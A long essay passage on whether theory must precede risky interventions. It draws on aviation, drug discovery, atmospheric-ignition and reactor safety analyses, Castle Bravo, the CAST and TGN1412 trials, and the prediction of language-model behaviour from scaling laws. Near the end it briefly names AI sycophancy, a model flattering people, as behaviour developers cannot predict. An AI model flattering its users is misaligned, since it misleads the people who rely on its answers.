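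The brothers also worked out their own theory of propellers. They had hoped to borrow one from shipbuilders, but shipbuilders relied on rules of thumb. So the brothers treated a propeller as a wing that travels in a spiral and used their tunnel data to calculate its thrust. Modern tests of reproductions have found that the propellers turned about three quarters or more of the engine's power into thrust.

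This work did not warn the Wright brothers of every problem. When they tilted the wings of their 1902 glider to turn, it sometimes swung the wrong way and slid into the ground. They fixed this by making the tail movable. Because they discovered the problem while gliding slowly, a few feet above soft sand, they could survive it and trace its cause fairly easily.

Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, went from a working model to a full-sized aircraft without the intermediate trials the Wrights made in their gliders. After flying unmanned models successfully in 1896, he built a piloted machine about four times as large and launched it from the roof of a houseboat. It fell into the Potomac twice in late 1903. People still argue over whether the launching gear or the frame was to blame.

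The Wrights lacked a theory of lift but could still predict a good deal about a wing that nobody had flown. They had a formula for how lift changes with speed and size, and they measured the numbers it needed in a wind tunnel. Aircraft engineers continued in this way for decades. Walter Vincenti, in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), describes tests of model propellers at Stanford between 1916 and 1926, in which William Durand and Everett Lesley varied one feature of the design after another. Designers could apply the results to full-sized propellers because they knew, from a fairly simple argument about proportions, which ratio of forward speed to rotation had to stay the same. This is an example of Marschak's maxim, since the designers needed a theory of what changes with size but not a complete theory of how air behaves.

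### Whether improvement stops without a theory

The economic historian Joel Mokyr has argued that the breadth of the knowledge supporting a technique matters more than whether that knowledge came first. In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), he distinguishes knowing how to do something from knowing about the world, and calls the knowledge about the world that supports a technique its *epistemic base*. When this base is at its narrowest, people know only that the technique works. The technique can still be very useful, but Mokyr argues that people soon stop improving it, because they cannot tell which changes are promising and waste effort on impossible ones. They also struggle to adapt it when circumstances change. He argues that this is why inventions before about 1800 tended to produce a burst of progress that then died away.

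Edward Jenner knew nothing about viruses or immunity when he showed in 1796 that infection with cowpox protects people from smallpox. His method, vaccination, saved a great many lives, but it was used against only one disease until Louis Pasteur and his colleagues began making vaccines against others around 1880. By then they had the germ theory of disease and some idea that a weakened germ might protect against a dangerous one.

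Mokyr's base is broader than a theory in the sense used here. It includes catalogues, measurements and craftsmen's observations, so the Wrights' tables would count. It can also include false beliefs, some of which help. People who drained swamps to get rid of bad air also got rid of mosquitoes, which reduced malaria. But the Navy's belief that acid prevented scurvy misled it into treating limes as a good substitute for lemons.

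The definition is so broad that the claim is hard to test. Whenever a technique keeps improving, a defender can say that the base was wide enough. Steamboats are a difficult case for the claim, since explosions per mile fell for 25 years while most engineers misunderstood what caused them. A defender could answer that mechanics already knew a lot about iron, pumps and valves. They probably did, but testing the claim still requires a measure of "narrow" that does not depend on whether progress continued.

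Mokyr's account is more persuasive about how theory and practice contribute to each other. Steam engines gave Carnot something to explain, and his theory later gave Rudolf Diesel a reason to think that a far more efficient engine was possible. Diesel began with the theory but still needed tests from 1893 to 1897 to produce a practical engine, which no longer followed his original plan. Thermodynamics came after Watt's engine but before Diesel's, so the sequence in LeCun's list may depend on where one starts.

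### The wheel experiment

In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019), Maxime Derex and colleagues tested whether people can improve something without understanding it. They gave volunteers a wheel with four spokes and a sliding weight on each, and asked them to position the weights so that the wheel would roll down a one-metre sloping track as quickly as possible.

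Each person had five attempts. The next person in the chain then saw the last two arrangements and how fast each had gone. Each chain had five people, and each version of the experiment had fourteen chains. In one version people received only the arrangements and speeds, while in the other they also received a written theory from the person before them.

The wheel rolls faster when the weights are near the hub, because less of the energy goes into making it spin. It also gets a better start if its centre of mass is slightly off the hub on the right side, so that gravity helps turn it. The best arrangement uses both effects.

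The wheels became considerably faster along the chains. The researchers tested understanding by showing people pairs of wheels and asking which would be faster, and the last people in the chains did little better than the first. Passing on written theories did not speed up the improvement. Most of the theories dealt with only one of the two effects, and people who inherited such a theory tended to try arrangements that fitted it. They came to understand that effect better and the other one worse.

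*Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (2021), by François Osiurak and colleagues, disputes this conclusion. They repeated part of the experiment and found that both the wheels and people's understanding of them improved along the chains. They take this as evidence that people reason about how a device works while they copy and adjust it. But the result cannot easily establish whether understanding led to the better wheels or followed from them, because people at the end of a chain see better wheels and may learn from them why they are better.

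The disagreement matters less for premise 4 than it seems to. Even if Derex and his colleagues are right, they studied a task that suits trial and error unusually well. Each result came within a minute, everyone agreed on what counted as success, and a bad wheel hurt nobody. A fast wheel also couldn't do damage that its maker wasn't measuring. The experiment is good evidence that people can improve what they measure without understanding it. The makers of leaded petrol also improved it by the measure they used, and they could have kept doing so without learning anything about the lead in children's blood.

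The inherited theories are more worrying for anyone who wants theory first. A volunteer who had been told, correctly, that weights should be near the hub was less likely to discover the other effect. A partial theory can therefore make people miss things they might otherwise have noticed, as happened on the rivers, where people believed that only sudden pressure bursts a boiler.

### Research before production

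In *Knowledge, Integration, and the Locus of Learning* (1994), the business economist Gary Pisano compared what companies gained from research in two industries with different amounts of theory. He studied 23 projects in which drug companies worked out how to manufacture a new product in quantity. Thirteen of the products came from ordinary chemical synthesis and ten from biotechnology, in which living cells make the drug.

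A company can try to solve problems in the laboratory before it moves to the factory, or move early and solve them there. Pisano found that more laboratory research went with faster development in the chemical projects, but not in the biotechnology ones. His explanation is that chemists had good theories of how a reaction changes between a flask and a large tank, so they could use laboratory results to predict what would happen in the factory. Biotechnologists could not do that reliably, because cells that thrived in a small vessel might behave differently in a large one for reasons nobody could identify beforehand. Companies therefore had to learn much of what they needed in the factory.

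With only 23 projects, a few unusual ones could have produced the pattern. The companies also chose their own methods, and biotechnology firms in those years may have been slower or less experienced for other reasons. Pisano measured time rather than harm, and a company that saves no time by doing research first may still avoid an accident.

If his explanation is right, though, research beforehand was most useful where theory was already strong, which is a problem for premise 4. Where theory was weak, and premise 1 gives the most reason for caution, people learned less from doing laboratory research first, because they needed some theory to know which small experiments would represent the large one. Pilot studies have the same problem when nobody knows what a small trial would leave out.

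### Medicines with and without a known target

Drug discovery provides a larger set of cases. Most modern drugs work by attaching to a particular molecule in the body, usually a protein, called the target. A company can start with a theory that a certain target matters in a disease and look for a chemical that affects it. Or it can test many chemicals on cells or animals to see which have the desired effect, which is called phenotypic screening. Phenotypic screening can find a drug before anyone knows how it works in the body.

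Chemists developed ezetimibe, a drug for high cholesterol, without knowing which protein it acted on. They were trying to block one enzyme when they found compounds that lowered cholesterol in hamsters far more than their effect on that enzyme could explain, and they pursued the effect. US regulators approved ezetimibe in 2002, and researchers identified its target, a protein in the gut wall that helps absorb cholesterol, in 2004.

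*How were new medicines discovered?* (2011), by David Swinney and Jason Anthony, examined the 75 drugs that worked in a new way and that US regulators approved between 1999 and 2008. Fifty were small molecules, the kind that chemists can usually make into pills. The paper traced 28 of these to phenotypic screening and 17 to a search that began with a target. The other five were based on natural substances. Phenotypic screening had produced more of the drugs even though the industry had by then put much of its effort into targets.

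However, they counted only successes, not attempts. If companies had run 1,000 phenotypic projects and 400 target-based ones, the 28 phenotypic successes would be a rate of 2.8 per cent and the 17 target-based successes a rate of 4.3 per cent, so the target-based approach would be better despite producing fewer drugs. Nobody has a full record of the projects that failed early.

The count also depends on definitions and dates. In *The discovery of first-in-class drugs* (2014), Jörg Eder and colleagues extended the period to 2013 and attributed 78 of 113 new kinds of drug to target-based work. They included biological drugs such as antibodies, which researchers nearly always design with a target in mind. They also limited "phenotypic screening" to tests of large numbers of chemicals with no target in mind, and found only eight cases. For another 25 drugs, chemists had started with a compound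 whose effects on the body were already known. Those chemists had no theory of the target but could rely on a known effect, as did the sailors who trusted lemon juice.

Eric Minikel and colleagues measured success rates instead, in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (2024). They sorted drugs that companies had tested in people by whether genetic evidence linked each drug's target to the disease. An example of such evidence is that people born with a version of the gene PCSK9 that doesn't work have low cholesterol and seldom get heart disease. This suggests that a drug blocking the gene's protein would have a similar effect, and such drugs now exist.

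Drugs with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely as those without it to get from the first human trials to approval. The ratio was 3.7 when the evidence came from rare inherited disorders, where researchers can usually be confident which gene is responsible. If 10 in 100 drugs without genetic support succeeded, 26 in 100 with it would, and 74 would still fail.

This is the best evidence here that having a modest theory beforehand improves the odds of success. But companies chose which targets to pursue, so it isn't an experiment, and diseases with good genetic evidence may be easier to treat for other reasons. Minikel and his colleagues also included only drugs with a known target, so we can't infer from their ratio how ezetimibe's chemists would have fared if they had waited until they knew the drug's target.

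The two studies are therefore compatible. Screening without a target may find many of the new kinds of medicine, while among drugs with a target, those backed by better evidence succeed more often. A company that demanded a confirmed target before starting would waste less on failures but miss some drugs. Either way, drugs still go through trials in animals and then in small groups of people, so nobody relies on theory alone to keep patients safe.

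Neither study separates drugs that failed because they did harm from those that did not work. Olesya Razuvayevskaya and colleagues did so in *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* (2024), using the reasons researchers gave for ending 28,561 trials early. When genetic evidence for a drug's target was weak, trials were more likely to stop because the drug did not work. Some kinds of trial were more likely to stop for safety reasons when the target was active in many tissues, or when damaging variants of its gene are unusually rare in the population, which suggests that people who carry them tend to fare badly. A company can look up both facts before it gives the drug to anyone. It could not use them to predict the specific side effect, but it would have a reason to start with a lower dose and watch more closely.

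## How much understanding is enough

People who are about to intervene, like the drug company choosing a cautious first dose, often have partial understanding. It usually falls into one of three grades.

- A *full theory* predicts what will happen under the untried condition. It need not cover anything else. The firm that knew its demand, its costs and its tax had a full theory of what a higher tax would do to its profit.
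- A *bounding argument* is a calculation showing that harm cannot exceed some limit, without predicting exactly what will happen. Someone who lends a gambler £50 has no idea what he will do with it, but she knows that she can't lose more than £50.
- A *plausible mechanism* is an account of why an intervention ought to work that nobody has tested against the outcome that matters. The Navy's belief that acid prevents scurvy was one.

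### Setting fire to the air

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller warned that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. Each fusion would release energy and heat more air, so the burning might spread through the whole atmosphere. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how Robert Oppenheimer travelled to Michigan to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe estimated that such a chain reaction was very unlikely. However, physicists had not measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and they could not test on a small scale whether the atmosphere would burn.

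Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a classified Los Alamos report, LA-602, in 1946. They did not try to predict what a fireball would do. They compared the rate at which fusion adds energy to hot air with the rate at which hot air loses it. Air loses energy because its electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei, and the surrounding air is transparent enough to let those rays escape. Burning can spread only if

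energy gained from fusion > energy lost as radiation

in each newly heated region. They called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". Unlike the factor that NASA officials claimed for the shuttle's O-rings, it compared two quantities that determine whether the feared event can happen at all.

Where a quantity was unknown, "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" used a value that exaggerated the danger. It assumed that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they collide, that each reaction releases 17.7 million electronvolts, and that all this energy stays where it is produced. It also checked whether hydrogen from steam over the oceans could make ignition more likely.

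Even on these assumptions, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The safety factor fell as the air got hotter, reaching about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees. Bombs heat air to a few million degrees. Heating a large enough sphere of air to the dangerous temperature would require completely fissioning more than a million kilograms of material, whereas the first bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. In the report's abstract, reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the three men wrote that only bombs that "greatly exceed the bombs now under consideration" could do it.

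This is a good bounding argument because its conclusion holds even when much is unknown. The three men did not need to know the true rate of fusion, as long as it was no higher than the rate they assumed. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured the rate with a purpose-built accelerator and found that it was lower.

The argument might still have left out a source of energy. A bound covers only the processes included in it, and a factor of 1.6 leaves little room for an extra one. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called for more work because of the argument's complexity and "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". They wrote the report a year after the first bomb test. The people who set off that bomb relied on Bethe's earlier estimates, which were not based on measured rates.

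### Building a reactor one layer at a time

Enrico Fermi's group started the first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1, on 2 December 1942, in a rackets court under a football stand. The reactor was a heap of graphite bricks with lumps of uranium inside. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three neutrons, which may split other nuclei. If each neutron leads on average to more than one in the next generation, the reaction grows. This average is called the reproduction factor, k. It depends on the purity of the materials and on how many neutrons escape through the surface, so the reaction dies out in a pile that is too small.

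*Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020) reports that Fermi's group first built 29 smaller piles, none of which could sustain a reaction. The physicists put a neutron source in each one, measured how the neutrons thinned out with distance, and calculated what k would be in an infinitely large pile of the same materials. The value was 0.87 for the first pile and did not exceed 1 until the ninth, which used purer uranium. They also tested each lot of graphite. In Germany, Walther Bothe mismeasured graphite and concluded that it captured too many neutrons, so the German programme turned to heavy water, which was hard to obtain.

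These tests gave a good idea of how large the full pile should be, but not the exact size at which it would become critical, meaning able to sustain the reaction. So the group measured neutrons as the pile grew. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) includes these readings:

| Layers built | Neutron count per minute | Square of effective radius ÷ count |
|---|---|---|
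| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 25 | 148 | 270 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

Uranium gives off a few neutrons by itself, and the pile multiplied them. If the materials had a k of exactly 1, the count would in theory grow with the square of the radius, and the last column would stay constant. Instead the column fell towards zero, which it would reach when the pile became critical. A straight line through the last two entries reaches zero at about layer 56, which was Fermi's figure. A line through the entries for layers 36 and 45 reaches zero at layer 53. This earlier forecast was wrong in the safe direction, since it would have made the builders careful sooner than necessary.

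Well before that point, they slid in strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, and removed them once a day to take a reading. Any one strip could stop the reaction, and they added weighted safety rods that would shoot in automatically if the neutron count rose too high.

None of this would have helped if the reaction had grown faster than anyone could move a rod. Fission releases most neutrons almost instantly, but about 0.65 per cent come later from the fragments of the split nuclei. Mumpower (2026) explains in *Nuclear fission* that without these *delayed neutrons* the number of neutrons would change within milliseconds, too fast for any mechanical control.

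With all the cadmium out, the finished pile had a k of about 1.0006. If all neutrons were prompt and a generation lasted a thousandth of a second, their number would grow by 0.06 per cent per generation and double in a little over one second. But about 0.65 per cent of the neutrons are delayed, by about 13 seconds on average, which lengthens the average generation to roughly 0.085 seconds and the doubling time to about a minute and a half. Fermi observed a doubling about every minute and found the pile "rather easy" to hold steady by hand.

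Delayed neutrons slow the reaction only until k exceeds about 1.0065, above which prompt neutrons alone can sustain it. At a k of 1.01, the number of neutrons would double in about a fifth of a second. *Critical Assemblies* (2021) notes that a nuclear weapon has to operate above this threshold. The finished pile's k exceeded 1 by less than a tenth of the amount needed to reach it.

Fermi also concluded that the true reproduction factors were about 0.003 or 0.004 higher than the small piles had indicated, around half the margin that delayed neutrons provide. A group that had built to a fixed plan and then pulled out every strip at once could have been much nearer to danger than it thought. Because Fermi's group measured as it built, the error only meant that the pile became critical before they had completed the planned sphere.

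Fermi's group was still putting the city's residents at risk. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, the scientists could not be certain of controlling the reaction, but they chose the site after Fermi gave assurances that an accident was very unlikely. When asked what he would do if something went wrong, Fermi said, "I will walk away – leisurely."

### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8, but the actual yield was 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses the test as an example of a sound theory applied through a faulty model.

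The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7. When lithium-6 absorbs a neutron, it produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily. The designers treated lithium-7 as inert, but a fast enough neutron can break it up, which produces tritium and leaves a neutron free to cause further reactions. This is the usual explanation of the extra yield. *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) introduces it as "oft reported".

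The designers had a theory of fusion that worked and had already set off a hydrogen bomb with a different fuel. When they changed the fuel, they left one of the new fuel's reactions out of the calculation. A laboratory could have studied that reaction with a small sample and a beam of fast neutrons.

The Bravo designers could also have protected themselves without knowing anything about lithium-7. Only about two fifths of the lithium was lithium-6. If the yield rose in proportion to the amount of lithium that reacts, counting all of it would raise the forecast from 6 megatons to 15. The exact match with the actual yield is a coincidence, because real explosions are not that simple, but the calculation would still have given them a reason to clear a larger area. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had reasoned similarly about nitrogen when they assumed that every collision caused a reaction. The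 Bravo designers instead made a best estimate, which does not protect against whatever it omits.

### Drugs that steadied the heartbeat

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the wrong part of the heart, and those who have a lot of them are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors had two drugs, encainide and flecainide, that suppressed the extra beats very well. Many prescribed them because they believed fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths, but they had no evidence that patients who took the drugs lived longer.

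The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, run by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, tested this. Its investigators first tried the drugs on each patient and kept only the patients whose extra beats went away. They then randomly assigned these patients to continue with the drug or take a placebo. Some doctors thought the treatment obviously worked and that it was wrong to withhold it. The investigators stopped this part of the trial in April 1989, after following patients for ten months on average.

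| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs had killed about one patient in every 21, probably because they slow electrical signals in heart muscle. In a damaged heart, a slow signal can travel in a circle and set off a much more dangerous rhythm than the one the drugs were meant to prevent. The extra beats seem to have been more a sign of damage than a cause of death.

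A doctor was unlikely to discover this from her own practice. If she had 21 such patients on the drugs, she would expect about two deaths in ten months instead of about one, among people she knew were in danger. The investigators continued with a third drug, moricizine. In its first two weeks, 17 of 665 patients taking it died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 not taking it.

The case for blocking PCSK9, the cholesterol gene, also depends on a drug affecting a disease by changing something doctors can measure. But the evidence from people born without a working version of the gene is about heart disease itself, the outcome patients care about. The heartbeat theory had no such evidence, and more studies of how well the drugs suppressed extra beats would not have provided it.

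### Six volunteers in London

On 13 March 2006, doctors at a research unit in Northwick Park Hospital gave six healthy men an antibody called TGN1412. The German company TeGenero had developed it to treat leukaemia and rheumatoid arthritis. It activates the immune system's T cells by attaching to CD28, a protein on their surface. Within about 90 minutes the men began to fall ill, and all six were soon in intensive care with failing organs. They survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

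Monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight and the men received 0.1, so the dose appeared to have a safety factor of 500. That factor applied to people only if human T cells respond to the antibody as monkey T cells do. Researchers at Britain's National Institute for Biological Standards and Control later found that the T cells probably responsible for the reaction carry CD28 in people but not in these monkeys. Pearl and Bareinboim's diagrams use a square to mark a difference between two populations, and here an arrow should have run from the square to the response itself.

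A simple piece of chemistry would have given a warning. When a drug binds to a receptor, the share of receptors it occupies is roughly

concentration ÷ (concentration + K)

where K is the concentration that fills half of them. An expert group appointed by the British government calculated that the men's first dose would have occupied about 90 per cent of their CD28. For that, the concentration has to be nine times K. To occupy only 10 per cent, it has to be a ninth of K, so a dose about 80 times smaller would have been enough to show whether the drug did anything.

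European regulators changed their guidance the following year. For drugs with this kind of risk, they advised companies to calculate the smallest dose likely to have any effect in people and consider it alongside the largest dose that does animals no harm. They also advised companies to treat one volunteer first and wait before treating the others. At Northwick Park, the men had received their infusions about ten minutes apart, so the last man got the drug before the first fell ill.

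Researchers in Russia later tested the same antibody, starting at a thousandth of the London dose. They gave 30 volunteers up to 7 micrograms per kilogram, and none had a reaction like the one in London. But raising the dose in small steps protects people only if signs of trouble appear at one dose before the next is disastrous, and that does not always happen. In 2016 a volunteer in Rennes died in a trial of another drug, after earlier groups had taken lower doses without serious harm.

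### When the safety argument may be wrong

The designers of Castle Bravo and the doctors at Northwick Park each had an argument that the outcome would stay within certain limits, and each argument contained a mistake that nobody had noticed. Ord and colleagues give a formula that allows for such mistakes. Let X be a disaster, and let A mean that the argument for safety is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

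where P(X|A) is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is its probability if the argument is not. A safety report can provide only P(X|A).

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose also that such arguments are unsound one time in a thousand, and that disaster then has a probability of 0.01. The formula gives

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

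or one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so a more impressive number in the report would make no difference. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance that the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth with a black hole at less than 1 in 10⁴⁰. With the other figures unchanged, the answer is still one in 100,000.

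Assuming that one scientific argument in a thousand is flawed is not pessimistic, since Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinised as closely as those in the leading journals. Longer arguments have more places to go wrong. One safety analysis for an earlier collider had about 30 steps, leading to the conclusion that the risk from "strange matter" (a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself) was below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error in the whole argument was 0.3 per cent.

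That collider's safety case had a flaw. Part of it relied on the fact that the Earth has survived billions of years of violent collisions caused by cosmic rays. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody could have observed anything else, since people exist only on planets that have survived. They repaired the argument using estimates of when planets form, and put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year. An argument can be unsound even when the activity is safe, so P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is unsound, may be very small.

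Critics can reasonably object that nobody knows how small the formula's second term is. Anyone who wants to stop an experiment can choose a large value, and could use the same reasoning to forbid dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that no known mechanism connects a dropped pencil with the end of the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal. That reply works for the pencil, but the value for a collider, a drug or the training of an AI model is still a matter of judgement. The formula is most useful for deciding what to work on next. Once the second term is much larger than the first, finding a separate argument helps more than refining the existing one.

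With the same figures, two independent arguments are both unsound one time in a million, which lowers the risk to about one in 100 million. But if both rest on an assumption that is wrong one time in 10,000, the risk is still about one in a million. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three largely separate arguments that black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would not threaten the Earth. Several theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, and charged ones made by cosmic rays would have been trapped in the Earth long ago. If they were both stable and neutral, cosmic rays would have made them inside dense stars, and any that grew fast enough to threaten the Earth would have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

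Ord and colleagues admired this but wanted more. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and the arguments had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsound, then the chance of disaster if they were unsound would have to be below 0.15 per cent. Ord and colleagues knew of no good reason to think it was that low.

### What to predict, and how to test it

Marschak's maxim that the theory people need depends on the change they are considering applies to harm as well as to profit. People need to predict the outcome they are worried about, under the conditions they are about to create. The heart drugs' defenders could predict the drugs' effect on extra heartbeats, but they needed to predict deaths. TeGenero knew which protein its antibody would bind, but not how human cells would respond. If people cannot predict the outcome itself, it is enough to know a limit on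 how bad it could be, if they would accept harm up to that limit.

A prediction deserves trust when it has survived tests that could have refuted it, and those tests should address the step people are least sure of. Fermi's small piles were useful because they used the same kinds of graphite and uranium as the large one. No number of monkey tests could have shown TeGenero whether people respond as monkeys do, which was the uncertain step. Testing a bounding argument means searching for something it leaves out, and people are bad at this when the argument is their own. Ord and colleagues suggest having a second team try to show that there is a danger.

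Trials are still necessary when the theory is good, because some quantities can only be measured and the theory may be wrong. But understanding changes how people run them. Fermi's group knew which quantity to watch for early signs of trouble, and had reason to think that one more layer could not take the pile from harmless to uncontrollable. Without both, adding layers would have been trial and error with a dangerous device.

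Nobody can safely test whether the atmosphere will ignite by trying to ignite part of it, so people who face that kind of risk have to rely on argument. The fourth premise, that people can obtain a good enough theory with acceptable effort, may then be easier to satisfy than it sounds. Physicists still cannot fully predict how a heavy nucleus splits, yet three people with a few pessimistic assumptions could show that burning air loses energy faster than it gains it, because energy is conserved and they knew the main ways it would be gained and lost. Doctors cannot do a comparable calculation for the immune system, so they give a very small dose to one volunteer and wait.

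## What can be predicted about an AI model before it is trained

AI developers can measure far more about a model than a doctor can about a patient's immune system. They can read every number inside the model, and they choose the training data and method. But they still learn much of what a model will do by building and testing it.

### How a model is trained

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is a long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers called *weights*, which start out random. Developers feed it a huge amount of text, cut into small pieces called *tokens*, and at each point the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. The training program checks which token really came next and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

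new weight = old weight − η × (how fast the error rises as the weight rises)

Here η is the *learning rate*, which sets the size of each step. After training on trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text. Developers then *fine-tune* it, training it further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI does this for ChatGPT. The company first trains the model on ideal responses written by people or by existing models. It then has the model write its own answers, rates them with a set of reward signals, and adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely.

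Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can record every weight at every step of training, and that the obstacle to a theory is complexity, because so many parts affect one another. Anyone who has the weights can work out a model's reply to a particular prompt, but only by running the model on it, which amounts to a trial. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ different prompts of 100 tokens, so nobody can run more than a tiny fraction of them. To predict the replies to the rest, developers would need a quicker way to work out the model's behaviour from its weights or training data.

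### What scaling laws predict

Developers can predict a model's average error before they train it. They measure this error as the *loss*, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 5 per cent would have a loss of 3. Within one family of models, the loss on new text follows a power law, known as a *scaling law*:

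loss = a × C⁻ᵇ

C is the amount of computing used in training, and researchers find a and b by fitting the formula to smaller models. Formulas of the same shape hold for the amount of data and the number of weights, as long as nothing else is in short supply. Suppose the loss is 3 at some starting budget and b is 0.05, roughly the value of b found in early studies of language models.

| Computing used | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
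|---|---|---|
| Starting budget | 3.00 | 5% |
| 10 times as much | 2.67 | 7% |
| 100 times | 2.38 | 9% |
| 1,000 times | 2.12 | 12% |
| 1,000,000 times | 1.50 | 22% |

Large AI models are expensive to train, but loss falls in a regular way as models get larger, so a company can train a few small models and forecast the loss of a much larger one before paying for it.

A scaling law is still only an observed pattern. Simon and colleagues say that nobody knows why the loss follows a power law, and that no existing theory can reliably calculate b for a realistic model in advance. The law has held across many sizes of model, which is a good reason to expect it to hold for the next size up, just as sailors could expect lemon juice to work on the next voyage. That record is a weaker reason to trust a forecast for a model a million times larger, or for one trained in a new way.

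The loss also doesn't measure most of what people want to know about a model. Suppose a task needs ten correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right half the time finishes the task about once in 1,000 attempts. Its success rate is 3 per cent if it gets each step right 70 per cent of the time, 35 per cent at 90 per cent, and 74 per cent at 97 per cent. Steady improvement in the steps can therefore look like a sudden new ability. Someone who knew how many steps the task took, and how the loss related to accuracy on each step, could have predicted the change, but for most useful tasks nobody knows either.

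How a model will behave is harder to predict than what it will be able to do. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) compares AI developers to chemical engineers, who control ingredients and conditions to get a chosen product. Developers can similarly aim for a chosen loss, but they don't know in advance exactly what the resulting model will be able to do or how it will behave. One reason is that many different settings of the weights give almost the same loss. If two models differ by 5 units of loss on one token in a million and have the same loss on all the others, their average losses differ by only 0.000005. No scaling law could distinguish them, even if that token determines whether the model helps someone build a weapon.

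### The case that a theory is on its way

Jamie Simon and thirteen co-authors think a real theory of how neural networks learn is emerging, which they want to call "learning mechanics". They acknowledge that developers found today's training methods largely by trial and error and that "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". They offer five lines of evidence for their view. Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly. They can also learn about large networks by imagining infinitely large ones. A few simple laws, including the scaling laws, describe overall results well. Networks with different designs and data often end up with similar internals. Researchers have also begun to understand the settings that developers choose before training.

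The learning rate is the most practical example. If it is too low, training wastes time, and if it is too high, the loss fluctuates or grows without limit. Developers used to search for a good value by trial and error. But each trial on a very large model is expensive, and the best value for a small model was usually wrong for a large one.

Theorists worked out why. A network consists of layers of units, and the number of units in a layer is its *width*. Each unit adds up signals from all the units in the layer below. Before training, the weights are random, so the signals partly cancel and the sum of n signals grows only in proportion to √n. A training step moves all the weights towards reducing the same error, so the changes reinforce one another and their sum grows in proportion to n. If a layer becomes 100 times as wide, a step of the same size changes the result about 100 times as much.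 For the middle layers, under the training methods most developers use, the remedy is to divide the learning rate by the width.

The full analysis sets the learning rate to η₀ × widthᶜ and works out which exponents still give sensible training as the width goes to infinity. Some exponents make training diverge or do nothing. With the rest, the network learns, and its internal features either stay frozen or change. Most tasks require features that change, which is the reason to use the second kind of scaling, called the maximal update parameterisation. Greg Yang and colleagues tested it in 2022 on networks of different widths. The best learning rate fell as the networks grew under the usual scaling but stayed almost the same under the new one. Developers can therefore find a good learning rate on a small, cheap model and use it on a large one.

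This resembles the propeller tests at Stanford, where engineers who could not calculate the airflow still knew which ratio to hold fixed when they changed the size. The theory describes infinitely wide networks, so it does not fully explain why it also works on finite ones. It also covers only how to train a model well, so knowing the right learning rate does not help a developer predict whether the model will flatter people.

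Simon and colleagues answer several objections to their programme. Some sceptics say that researchers have looked for such a theory for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that large networks have worked well only recently, that experiments on them are quick, and that most sciences took decades to develop. This is a fair answer, but they don't say when a theory might arrive, and premise 4 depends on how long people would have to wait. They accept that explaining a whole language model from first principles will take a lot of work, and hope that "local theories" of single parts will be useful in the meantime, as the theory of learning rates already is. They agree with critics who say we need a theory of data, but think we need both. Some people expect AI to work out the theory before humans do. Simon and colleagues doubt that it will do so alone, and add that people who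 want to oversee AI will need a theory they can follow.

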